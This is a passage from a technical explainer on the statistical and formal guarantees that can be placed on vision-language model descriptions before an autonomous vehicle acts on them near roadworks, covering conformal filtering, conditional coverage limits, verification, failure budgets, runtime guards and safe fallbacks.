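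Their filter scores a claim by how much less probable it becomes when a black image replaces the photograph. If "there is a kite" is about as probable without the photograph, the photograph offers little support for it. Claims about small objects often get low scores even when the objects are there. The proposed remedy, *Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition* (BCEA), re-examines borderline claims. It crops five overlapping sections from the photograph, scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score. In one example, the score for a claim about a kite rose from 0.08 to 1.30 after the system zoomed in on the kite.

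The guarantee no longer holds if the system looks again and uses the highest of each claim's scores, but keeps its old threshold. The highest score can't be lower than the original, so more claims pass, including false ones. The researchers tried this on 300 random divisions of their data, and the error rate exceeded its limit every time.

Recalculating the threshold from scores that already include the second look fixes this. Calibration claims and new claims then go through the same procedure, so they remain exchangeable. In one example, the threshold rose from 0.16 to 0.49. The deployer also has to decide in advance which scores count as borderline. If it used the calibration data to decide, the procedure would depend on the calibration claims but not on the new ones.

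BCEA guarantees, with 90 percent confidence, that false claims make up no more than a chosen share of the claims the system lets through. This share excludes withheld claims, so empty descriptions can't lower it. The table gives the answer rate for LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 photographs with one claim each.

| Limit on false claims | Plain filter | With a second look | Second look with the old threshold (no guarantee) |
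|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 80% |

At the 5 percent limit, the second look makes the results worse, because BCEA tests many combinations of thresholds and borderline ranges and must allow for the chance that one passes by luck.

The researchers also tested claims from LLaVA's own captions, taking one object from each of 1,563 captions. LLaVA had hallucinated 20.6 percent of these objects. With a 10 percent limit, the answer rate was 34 percent with a second look and 24 percent without one. With a 5 percent limit, neither system could accept any claims.

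Claims about position need a different check. Replacing the photograph with a black image makes "the ball is to the left of the person" and "the ball is to the right of the person" less probable by similar amounts, because both objects are in the photograph. Mirroring the photograph makes the true claim false, and comparing the original with the mirrored version raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. The researchers found nothing that worked for colours, numbers, or whether one object is above another, and they did not test words on signs. At the roadworks, BCEA might confirm that there is a worker and which side of the cones he is on, but not the colour of his vest.

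### An omitted worker stays omitted

The guarantee, like the confidence scores behind it, covers only what the model wrote, so a filter can't restore a worker the description leaves out. Li and colleagues deliberately leave omissions to future research. The filter may even delete a true but low-scoring claim about a half-hidden worker to meet its guarantee.

A deployer can use the same mathematics to limit omissions by asking the model directly about what it might omit. Suppose the deployer collects 199 scenes that contain a worker, asks the model whether there is a person on the road in each, and takes the tenth lowest probability of "yes" as the threshold. The system then reports a person whenever the probability is at least that high. If new scenes with workers are exchangeable with the 199, the system will report a person in at least 95 percent of them on average.

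This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If the model gives several of the kneeling workers a probability close to zero, the threshold will be so low that the vehicle brakes for almost every barrel.

### Errors in the labels

The guarantee assumes that the calibration labels are correct. ConfLVLM's labels came from GPT-4o, which was instructed to ignore minor differences, "especially in spatial relationships". That instruction is reasonable for holiday photographs, but at the roadworks it matters whether a worker is beside the lane or in it. Two people also labelled 1,182 of the claims, and their labels agreed well with GPT-4o's, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For IntroConformal's other collections, one person agreed with GPT-5.4 on 86 percent of 372 claims.

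If the labeller overlooks errors, the deployer has to add them to the promised level:

true error rate ≤ α + share of descriptions that contain an error but that the labeller would pass

With a 5 percent level and a labeller that would wrongly pass 3 percent of filtered descriptions, the true limit is 8 percent.

Random labelling mistakes mainly make the filter too strict. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues reversed 10 percent of the calibration labels at random, the average share of false claims fell from 5.4 to 0.1 percent, but the share of empty descriptions rose from 25 to 68 percent. The threshold rose because many true claims with high scores were now labelled false. Systematic mistakes can make the filter too lenient. If the labeller and the model both read a blurred STOP as SLOW, the labeller will mark the model's error as correct, and the threshold will stay too low.

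### One in a million

The threshold has to be one of the n calibration scores, so its rank, (n + 1) × (1 − α), can't be greater than n. This means that

n ≥ 1/α − 1

An error level of 5 percent requires at least 19 calibration scenes, 1 percent requires 99, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer scenes, the system can meet the guarantee only by returning every possible answer or an empty description.

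With exactly the minimum number of calibration scenes, the threshold is the most extreme score in the calibration set, so a single odd scene can determine it. For a claim filter with a target error rate of one in a million, the threshold would be the highest score that any false claim received in 999,999 descriptions. One false claim with a very high score would make the filter delete nearly everything.

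The method is much more practical at moderate error levels. ConfLVLM stayed within its chosen levels with as few as 50 calibration photographs, although the results varied more. But a 5 percent error level is far too high for the vehicle.

### When the site changes

If the deployer calibrates the system on quiet streets by day, then sends the vehicle to a motorway at night, the new scenes are not exchangeable with the calibration scenes. Their scores may exceed the threshold far more often than 5 percent of the time. The system would still produce sets or filtered descriptions, with no sign that the guarantee no longer held.

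Exchangeability can also fail without a change of site, for example if the 199 calibration images come from only ten video clips. Taking one image from each encounter with a worker avoids this problem, and BCEA uses one claim per photograph for a similar reason. A new version of the model also requires recalibration, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn.

*Weighted conformal prediction* can correct for a known change in the mix of scenes. Suppose night scenes make up 10 percent of the calibration set but 50 percent of scenes at the new site, and the rest are day scenes. Each scene's weight is the share of that type of scene at the new site divided by its share in the calibration set, which is 5 for night scenes and about 0.56 for day scenes. The deployer sorts the scores and adds up the corresponding weights until they reach 95 percent of the total, which includes the new scene's weight. The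 score at that point is the threshold.

This weighting restores the average guarantee if the weights are right and night scenes at the new site are like those in the calibration set. In practice, sites differ in many ways at once, so the deployer has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee becomes approximate. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, in this example from 199 scenes to about 70. Weighting can't help with kinds of scenes that are missing from the calibration set.

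For gradual change, Li and colleagues suggest updating the calibration set regularly or giving older examples less weight. The error rate is then guaranteed to be at most α plus a penalty that depends on how far conditions have drifted, which the deployer can't measure directly. For larger changes, they suggest adding a detector for unfamiliar images, though it will miss some.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need exchangeability. It changes the error level after each answer:

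next level = current level + g × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the last answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and g controls how fast the level changes. With a target of 5 percent and g = 0.01, each wrong answer lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the system more cautious. Each right answer raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 right answers offset one wrong one. If the level falls below zero, the system returns every possible answer until the level is no longer negative. Starting from a level of 5 percent, the share of wrong answers over 10,000 scenes will be within one percentage point of the target, however the scenes change.

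But this guarantee holds only over the long run. The system could be right for hours on empty roads, then wrong about each of the first ten workers at a new site, and still meet its target. It also needs to know whether each answer was right before it can adjust, so someone would have to check the vehicle's pictures. If nobody does and the system misses a worker, it may not get any feedback until the vehicle hits him.

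## Can a guarantee cover one particular scene or kind of scene?

A conformal guarantee of 95 percent is an average over all the scenes a system meets. A worker kneeling behind a barrel would want a guarantee for the scene he is in, or at least for scenes like it. A supplier could make three different promises about reading the sign in a worker's hand:

- Over all scenes, the set of answers contains the right one at least 95 percent of the time.
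- Within a named slice, such as scenes at night, it does so at least 95 percent of the time.
- For this particular scene, the chance that it does so is at least 95 percent.

The first is a *marginal guarantee*, and the other two are *conditional guarantees*. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone else.

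At the roadworks, suppose that 4 percent of scenes show a worker in reflective gear. If the set never contains the right answer in those scenes and contains it 99 percent of the time in the rest, overall coverage is

0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504

A supplier can keep a marginal promise even if the errors are concentrated in one kind of scene. If the overall error rate is α, the error rate in a slice that makes up a share w of all scenes can be as high as α ÷ w, up to a maximum of 100 percent. When α is 5 percent, the error rate can reach 10 percent in a slice that makes up half of all scenes, and 50 percent in one that makes up a tenth. Slices of 5 percent or less have no protection, as with an accuracy score, because every description in them could be wrong.

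Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses similar reasoning to bound how many scenes can have poor coverage. For any share δ, at least 1 − δ of scenes have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 95 percent coverage overall (α = 0.05), at least 80 percent of scenes have coverage of 75 percent or more, and at least 90 percent have coverage of 50 percent or more. A second formula uses the variance of coverage and gives a tighter bound if coverage varies little from scene to scene. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, Colombo estimated this variance at about 0.007. If that estimate is right, 90 percent of the photographs had coverage of at least 70 percent, but the guaranteed minimum for 99 percent of them is only 12 percent. Neither formula identifies which scenes have poor coverage.

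### Why no method can promise it for every scene

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful guarantee can hold for every individual scene if it must hold for any distribution of scenes and answers, the deployer has a limited number of calibration scenes, and no exact scene has any real chance of appearing twice. Under these conditions, any method that meets a 95 percent guarantee for every scene must include each possible answer at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the picture shows. If the possible answers are STOP, SLOW, blank and unreadable, the average set contains at least 3.8 of the four. A system could meet the guarantee without a camera by returning all four answers 95 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise.

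The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, for some group of scenes, the method leaves out STOP more than 5 percent of the time. Take a part of this group that accounts for one scene in a million. The chance that 199 calibration scenes include one of these is about 0.02 percent. Now suppose a second world is identical except that the sign always reads STOP in these rare scenes. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method will still leave out STOP too often. This violates the guarantee in the second world, but the guarantee must hold in every possible world. The same argument applies to SLOW and the other two answers.

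Vovk notes that if an object recurs, a method can give useful guarantees for it by using only the earlier cases of that object. An exact digital photograph could recur, because the number of possible photographs is finite, but no calibration set will contain a hundred identical photographs of one street.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee that covers every group making up at least a share δ of all scenes, rather than every individual scene. A simple way to achieve this is to lower the overall error level from α to α × δ. With α = 0.05 and groups of at least 4 percent, the overall level becomes 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 percent, which usually means much larger sets. They proved that no method can do substantially better.

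The reason is easiest to see when the picture determines what the sign reads. Someone could gather all the scenes in which the set is wrong and add other scenes until the group made up 4 percent of the total. If the overall error rate were above 0.2 percent, this group's error rate would be above 5 percent. The guarantee covers this group even though nobody would have a reason to name it.

A guarantee limited to sensible groups of scenes is more realistic. Barber and colleagues consider groups made up of all cases within some distance of a central point. Suppose an encoder represents each scene as d numbers and the deployer has n calibration scenes. Once d reaches 2n + 1, a guarantee for all such groups above a given size is again no better than the easy method. With 199 calibration scenes, that happens at 399 numbers, and many encoders produce longer vectors. The guarantee becomes practical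 when the deployer has far more calibration scenes than each vector has numbers, or names a short list of groups in advance.

Another option is to assume that similar scenes have similar chances of error. Methods that make such assumptions can approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but nobody can check the assumption for every scene. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to calibration images whose vectors resemble the new image's. This improved coverage within individual classes, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all images.

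### Calibrating each slice separately

The simplest way to get a guarantee for a slice is to calibrate on that slice alone. The deployer runs the conformal procedure once on day scenes and once on night scenes, and each new scene gets the threshold for its own slice.

Vovk tested this idea on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5 percent. With a single threshold, the error rate over eight random splits of the data averaged 5.75 percent overall, but 3.6 percent for ordinary email and 9.1 percent for spam. Calibrating separately for each kind of email brought the rate to about 5.1 percent for both.

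Each slice then needs its own data. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 cases. With 100 cases and a 5 percent error level, nine in ten calibration sets would give coverage between about 91 and 98 percent. If a slice makes up 4 percent of scenes, a random sample would need about 2,500 scenes to include 100 from it. If the acceptable error level for scenes with children is one in 10,000, the deployer needs at least 9,999 such scenes.

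Small slices also weaken the filters that delete doubtful claims from descriptions. The filter from Atabuzzaman and colleagues adds a safety margin of 5.4 percentage points when it has 400 calibration photographs. A slice making up 4 percent of those photographs would have only 16, and the same formula would give a margin of 27 points. That margin alone exceeds a 10 percent limit on false claims, so no threshold could meet such a limit.

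Calibrating each group separately can fail when groups are small. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which tested predictions about Alzheimer's patients over time, separate calibration fell short of the target in 71 percent of high-risk subgroups. For one rare subgroup, the predicted ranges were as little as a fifth as wide as those from pooled data, and they missed the true values. Ranges can probably become too narrow when a hard group's few calibration cases happen to be easy ones.

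### Slices that overlap

Calibrating separately for each kind of scene works only if every scene belongs to just one kind, and a night scene with a worker in reflective gear belongs to at least two. Calibrating for every combination of kinds instead would need far too much data.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that covers overlapping groups. A scene's threshold is the sum of separate adjustments for each group it belongs to. For example, the threshold might start at 0.90 for every scene, with 0.05 added at night and 0.03 added for reflective gear, so a night scene with reflective gear gets 0.98. A program chooses the adjustments so that about 95 percent of the scores in each group fall at or below their thresholds. The program includes the new scene in this calculation by trying each possible answer in turn.

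If there are k groups and n calibration scenes, coverage in a group with share w satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + k ÷ [(n + 1) × w]

The upper limit assumes that scores don't tie. With 20 groups, 1,999 scenes and a group with a 4 percent share, the last term is 25 points. Coverage could then be anywhere from 95 to 100 percent, so the sets may be much larger than necessary. With 19,999 scenes, coverage is between 95 and 97.5 percent. A version that makes some borderline choices at random achieves exactly 95 percent, whatever the number of scenes.

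These figures are again averages over possible calibration sets. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on how far coverage in a group can fall short for the particular calibration set the deployer has. In its simplest form, the limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of scenes, so it is 25 times looser for a group that makes up 4 percent of scenes than for all scenes together.

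Adding groups just in case can make the sets larger. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, this happened even with features that had nothing to do with the answer. At the roadworks, larger sets mean that the vehicle stops more often because it can't distinguish STOP from SLOW.

### Who names the slices?

Someone has to list the slices that the guarantee covers. The supplier knows which pictures the model was trained on and where it has failed for other customers, while the deployer knows the streets and the harm each error could do. Accident records and complaints can help identify more slices, but only after something has gone wrong.

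A guarantee for a slice is still an average over that slice. Suppose the deployer lists "workers at night", and 4 percent of those workers wear reflective strips. The system can fail on every worker with strips and still meet its 95 percent guarantee for the slice, because the guarantee allows 5 percent of cases to fail. The deployer can list the smaller slice too, but needs enough data for it.

### Which slice is this scene in?

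To apply a slice's threshold, the system must first identify the scene as belonging to that slice. A clock or light sensor can identify night scenes. Scenes with a child in them are much harder to identify, because the system would depend on the model to detect the child, and the threshold is meant for children the model might miss.

A guarantee can cover each slice when the slices are the possible answers themselves, as in Vovk's spam filter. To decide whether STOP belongs in the set, the system compares its score only with scores from calibration scenes where the sign really read STOP. It does the same for SLOW and the other answers. If the new sign reads STOP, the set will include STOP at least 95 percent of the time on average, even if the model ranks SLOW as more likely. The system doesn't need to know the slice in advance, because it tries every answer. But if the model often misreads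 STOP signs, the threshold for STOP becomes so lenient that STOP appears in nearly every set.

For other slices, the system can estimate membership. Gibbs and colleagues tried this on the task of identifying which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received, using microscope images. Error rates differed between experiments, but new images aren't labelled by experiment. They therefore trained a second program to estimate the probability that an image came from each experiment, and used these probabilities in place of group membership. Coverage was close to the target in every experiment, whereas with ordinary conformal prediction it varied widely between experiments. However, all the test images came from 14 experiments that were also in the second program's training data.

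*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows uncertain membership, but its theoretical result assumes the membership probabilities are known. In the roadworks case, a model would have to estimate them, and its estimates may be poor in exactly the scenes the deployer is worried about.

The deployer can avoid the question by using the most cautious threshold everywhere. This protects every listed slice, but Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that protecting the hardest group can make the prediction sets larger for every group.

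### A proof about one picture

*Formal verification* proves a statement about a single picture. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so a program can compute which outputs are possible if every pixel varies within a small range, such as two levels of brightness out of 255.

For example, suppose the last step of a sign reader calculates 3x − 2y and answers STOP if the result is positive. If the program has shown that x stays between 0.5 and 0.6 and y between 0.4 and 0.5, the result is at least 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The answer is therefore STOP for every picture in the range, including untested ones. Researchers developed much of this work to protect networks against deliberately altered images, but the proof covers any change within the range, whatever its cause.

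In a deep network, the possible ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, until the program can no longer rule out either answer. More exact methods divide the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Engineers have mostly verified networks far smaller than a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about eight billion adjustable numbers. Descriptions are even harder to verify than single answers, because if a small change to the picture could change the third word, the program has to follow every sentence that might result.

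*Randomised smoothing* is easier to apply to large models, because it uses only their answers. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, which is above one half. That answer can't change as long as the change to the picture is smaller than

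radius = σ × z(p)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model reads STOP in all of 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25. Then, with 99.9 percent confidence, p is at least 0.993 and the radius is 0.62. This radius covers very little, since turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. A colour image of 448 × 448 pixels contains about 602,000 values, so brightening all of it by one level out of 255 is a change of 3.04. The system also has to run the model 1,000 times for each answer, which is a problem for a vehicle that needs a new description every second.

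Smoothing needs answers that can be counted as votes, so it suits a vision-language model that chooses between STOP, SLOW, blank and unreadable. If the model writes free descriptions, a second program can sort them into a few classes, such as those that mention a person and those that don't, and count how many fall into each. The certificate then applies only to the class, so every other claim in the description could still change. As of 2026, practical guarantees for whole descriptions are still mainly statistical, like that of Atabuzzaman and colleagues, and average over photographs.

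### Stable but wrong

Both methods prove that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A program that always answers SLOW would get a perfect certificate for every picture. Similarly, a model that reads a STOP sign as SLOW in all 1,000 noisy copies gets the same certificate as one that reads it correctly in all of them.

Sometimes a small change to the picture should change the answer. Suppose a distant child is 12 pixels tall and 4 pixels wide, which is 48 pixels or 144 colour values. At night, the child might be lighter than the road by only 5 percent of the brightness scale. Adding this child to a picture of an empty road changes the picture by √144 × 0.05 = 0.6, just inside the certified radius of 0.62. If the system has a certificate for "no person" on the empty road, it must also answer "no person" when the child is there.

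To prove that a description is correct, engineers would need a formal definition of what makes it true. They can write one for a braking rule, such as "if the measured distance is below 10 metres, apply the brakes", but there is none for "there is a child holding a bat". Such a definition would have to determine whether any possible image shows this, even if the child is seen from behind, the bat is plastic or a coat half hides it. A program that could do this would be a perfect recogniser, and the deployer could use it instead of the model.

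Some objects are easier to specify. A STOP sign has a standard shape and lettering, so engineers can define a family of pictures by drawing the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. A proof could then show that the model reads the sign correctly in every picture in the family. It wouldn't cover a sign with mud on it or a thumb over the S unless the engineers had included such pictures in the family.

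### Contracts for perception

Engineers can partly avoid the problem by proving the safety of the control program instead. A *perception contract* states how large perception errors may be under given conditions. Engineers then prove that the machine is safe as long as errors stay within those limits.

For example, suppose a contract for daylight scenes states that the reported distance to a person is never more than 3 metres too long. At 25 miles per hour, the vehicle travels 11.2 metres between descriptions and needs about 16 metres to react and stop. To stop in time for someone standing in the road, it should brake whenever the reported distance is at most

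16 + 11.2 + 3 = 30.2 metres

The proof uses only distances and speeds, so nobody has to define a person in pixels. It assumes that the person comes into view early enough and that the contract holds, and the second assumption still needs testing. If 3,000 independent approaches in daylight produce no violation, the deployer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such approaches would violate the contract. That figure is an average, so the contract could still fail often in some kinds of daylight scene. If tests show large errors at dusk, the engineers can exclude dusk from the contract, but the vehicle then needs another safe way to operate at dusk.

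Most descriptions don't give distances, so a contract for text would have to cover the claims a description makes. It might require the description to mention a person whenever someone within 30 metres is at least half visible. Testers can check this against test pictures and count the failures. On the road, though, the vehicle can't determine whether the contract applies to the current scene. If someone is partly hidden behind a barrel, the vehicle would first have to detect him and measure how much of him is visible.

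## What must be guaranteed before a machine acts on a description?

The vehicle at the roadworks can be safe without perfect descriptions. It can brake for a possible worker, and a second sensor can detect some of what the description omits. How good the descriptions must be therefore depends on how the vehicle uses them and on what else would protect a worker if a description were wrong.

### How likely must a person be before the vehicle brakes?

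Suppose the model puts the chance of a person in the vehicle's path at p. Let B be the cost of braking when nobody is there, and C the cost of hitting someone. If the vehicle brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × B, because the stop is wasted only if the road is empty. If it drives on, its expected cost is p × C. It should therefore brake when p × C is larger than (1 − p) × B. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, and the rule becomes

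brake if p > B ÷ C

If the deployer would accept 100,000 needless stops to prevent one collision, the vehicle should brake whenever p, the probability that a person is present, is above 0.00001. A threshold of 0.5, where the vehicle brakes only if a person is more likely present than not, would be 50,000 times too high.

This decision depends on whether the model is right about probabilities near 0.00001, which a 95 percent accuracy figure doesn't measure. Suppose the model estimates a one-in-a-million chance that someone is hidden behind a barrel, in a kind of scene where the true rate is one in 10,000. The vehicle drives on, and over 10,000 such scenes it avoids almost 10,000 needless stops but hits one person, which is ten times worse by the deployer's weighting of the two errors. Yet the description "the lane is clear" is right 99.99 percent of the time, and the calibration gap of 0.01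 percentage points would be too small to appear in the usual summary. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 of these "clear" scenes contain a person, testers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find nobody.

Because a finished description comes without a score, the control program has to infer the probability from how common people are in such scenes and how often the model misses them. If the model rarely hallucinates people, then after a description that mentions nobody,

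chance of a person ≈ share of scenes with a person × model's miss rate

On a quiet road where one scene in 10,000 contains a person, a model that misses 5 percent of people leaves a 0.000005 chance that a person is present but missed. That is half the braking threshold, so the vehicle can drive on. At roadworks where one scene in 100 contains a person, the same model leaves a chance of 0.0005, which is 50 times the threshold. The vehicle would have to stay where it was unless its model missed no more than about one person in 1,000.

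Slowing down is often better than stopping or carrying on. Frueh reports the National Academies' advice that a self-driving car should slow down and take more pictures when its uncertainty is high. Suppose slowing down is a tenth as bad as stopping and reduces the expected harm by 90 percent. With the same 1 to 100,000 ratio, the car should carry on if the chance that a person is present is below about one in 900,000, stop if it is above about one in 11,000, and slow down in between. This calculation leaves out the benefit of getting closer, clearer pictures next.

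The ratio also changes with the traffic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo taxis between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of those drivers failed to stop in time, but when a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. On a fast road with a truck close behind, needless braking might do a hundred times as much harm, which would raise the threshold to 0.001. The vehicle therefore needs to detect what is behind it as well as what is in front.

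### A failure budget for missed workers

The braking rule covers one scene at a time and does not limit the total harm. To limit the total, engineers draw up a *failure budget*, which divides an acceptable rate of dangerous failures among the parts of the system. Suppose the deployer accepts 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for safety integrity level 3, and the vehicle meets one worker each hour. For simplicity, the whole budget goes to missed workers, although brakes and computers fail too.

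The vehicle has a second sensor, such as radar, and stops if either the description or the sensor reports a worker. It then fails only when both miss the same person:

failures per hour = workers met per hour × description's miss rate × share of those workers the sensor also misses

If the sensor misses one worker in 10,000 and its misses are independent of the model's, the description can omit one worker in 1,000 and still meet the target of 10⁻⁷, because 0.001 × 0.0001 is 10⁻⁷. But some conditions cause both to miss the same worker. If the sensor misses 1 percent of the workers the model misses, the joint rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the target.

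| Workers the description omits | Share of those the sensor also misses | Dangerous failures per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | meets it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 times too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | meets it |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 times too high |

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A barrel can hide a worker from both the camera and the radar, mud can cover both if they sit behind the same panel, and a power fault can shut both down. Testing the sensor by itself would not reveal the problem. In ten million encounters, a sensor that misses one worker in 10,000 misses about 1,000. If its failures are independent of the model's, the description also omits about one of those 1,000 workers. With the 1 percent overlap, the description omits 100 of them, even though the sensor's own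 miss rate is the same.

Measuring the overlap directly takes an enormous amount of data. To show that the sensor misses no more than one in 10,000 of the workers the description omits, testers need about 30,000 cases in which the description omits a worker, and the sensor must detect the worker in every case. If the description omits a worker once per 1,000 encounters, collecting those cases takes about 30 million encounters. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and John Rushby of the research institute SRI agree that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable. But they call it naive to multiply the components' failure rates, for the same reason that Littlewood and Strigini gave for separately written programs.

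Extra sensors also help only if the program combines their data sensibly. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then classified her as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the program never established where she was heading. A rule that stopped the car for any large object in its path would not have depended on the labels, but it would have caused more false alarms.

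### Guards that don't read the description

A *runtime monitor*, or guard, checks a system while it is running and intervenes when something looks unsafe. Engineers may be able to understand and verify a simple guard even if they can't verify the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, without any information about why the AI flew that way.

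A guard for the roadworks vehicle must locate people using its own observations of the road, not the description. If the description omits a worker, a guard that relies on it will also miss him and approve a plan to drive through him.

One option is an emergency brake that uses radar and a fixed rule, such as stopping for any solid object within stopping distance. This guard doesn't have to recognise a worker, but it acts late and abruptly, and it may stop for a cardboard box. It also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite AAA tests in which current automatic brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Automatic emergency brakes can also be unreliable despite their simple purpose, as the two cars that hit dummies in reflective strips were using them.

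Nuclear power stations put a limitation system between the normal control system and the crude shutdown system. The control system runs the plant, the limitation system steps in when conditions drift, and the shutdown system is the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system just has to make shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive.

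Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A second AI system, with separate perception software and a more cautious purpose, treats the object as an unknown obstacle and changes lanes early. If that system also fails, the emergency brake stops the car. In Frueh's article, Dietterich similarly says the design must detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

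This approach minimizes trust in the AI. The alternative is to make the AI trustworthy through better data, training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the guards but concede that both approaches are necessary, because the emergency brake's simple rule ignores most of what a driver needs to know, and nobody has a good way to perceive a busy street without machine learning.

A guard can also store what earlier descriptions contained. If one description mentions a worker beside a barrel and the next doesn't, the guard can treat him as hidden behind the barrel until it has evidence that he has left. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that predicts what its sensors should detect next and treats a large difference as a reason to investigate. This method would help with a worker who disappears, but not with one whom the model never detected. In their example, a system that can't detect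 white trucks against clouds doesn't predict them either, so it finds no difference to investigate before it collides with one.

### Keeping the vehicle where it works

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain streets, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 25 miles per hour. A narrow domain removes hard cases and makes the remaining ones easier to test. In Frueh's article, Pappas says that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a level of safety, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

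The National Academies report gives an example of how a small change in conditions can affect a machine much more than people. A drone trained by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones, because the model had learned to fly one particular course extremely well.

A restriction can also reduce how often the vehicle depends on the description. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle could run on its own track instead of sharing a road, so that it would no longer need sophisticated perception. At the roadworks, the deployer could put a solid barrier between the workers and the lane. If the vehicle then met a worker in its path once in 1,000 hours instead of once an hour, the second sensor's miss rate of one in 10,000 would meet the 10⁻⁷ target by itself, even if the description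 omitted every worker.

All of this applies only if the vehicle stays inside its domain. A clock, a position signal and a rain sensor can enforce some limits. Others, such as "no children nearby", require the perception that the deployer is trying not to rely on. The operator also has to be willing to shrink the domain when it learns something new. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Federal records then showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

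### Somewhere safe to stop

When a monitor detects a problem or the vehicle leaves its domain, the vehicle needs a *fallback*, an action that is safe even when something has gone wrong. For a road vehicle, the obvious choice is to stop.

In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding AI reports that the car stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The car had correctly detected that it couldn't continue, but its fallback of stopping in the lane created a new hazard.

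The failure budget must include crashes caused by the fallback itself. If the monitor stops the vehicle once an hour and one stop in a million leads to a serious crash, the stops add 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, ten times the whole budget. The deployer can stop the vehicle less often or make each stop safer, for example by using only routes with somewhere to pull over. The vehicle must also be able to pull over without the part that failed. For example, if a blinded camera triggers the stop, the vehicle can't use that camera to find the kerb.

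Stopping can harm people who never appear in the vehicle's crash record. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A vehicle stopped at roadworks with a single open lane could block an ambulance.

### Robots that ask for help

A machine can also hand a doubtful decision to a person. KnowNo, a robot-planning system from 2023, was an early use of conformal prediction to decide when to do this. The robot considers a set of possible actions and asks for help if more than one remains plausible. The developers set the threshold for plausibility using the least certain step in each plan, because a plan fails if any step is wrong.

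The same difficulty affects a robot that follows directions through a building. Errors add up over the steps of a route as they do over the claims in a description, and one mistake can lead to others because, after a wrong turn, the robot sees rooms that are not on its route.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested a remedy on models that follow written instructions to move through photographed buildings. At each step, the model chooses a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. Ordinary conformal prediction treats every step as a separate example. On the first of the paper's two datasets, its sets of candidate actions were meant to contain the right action in 90 percent of steps but did so in only 85 to 89 percent.

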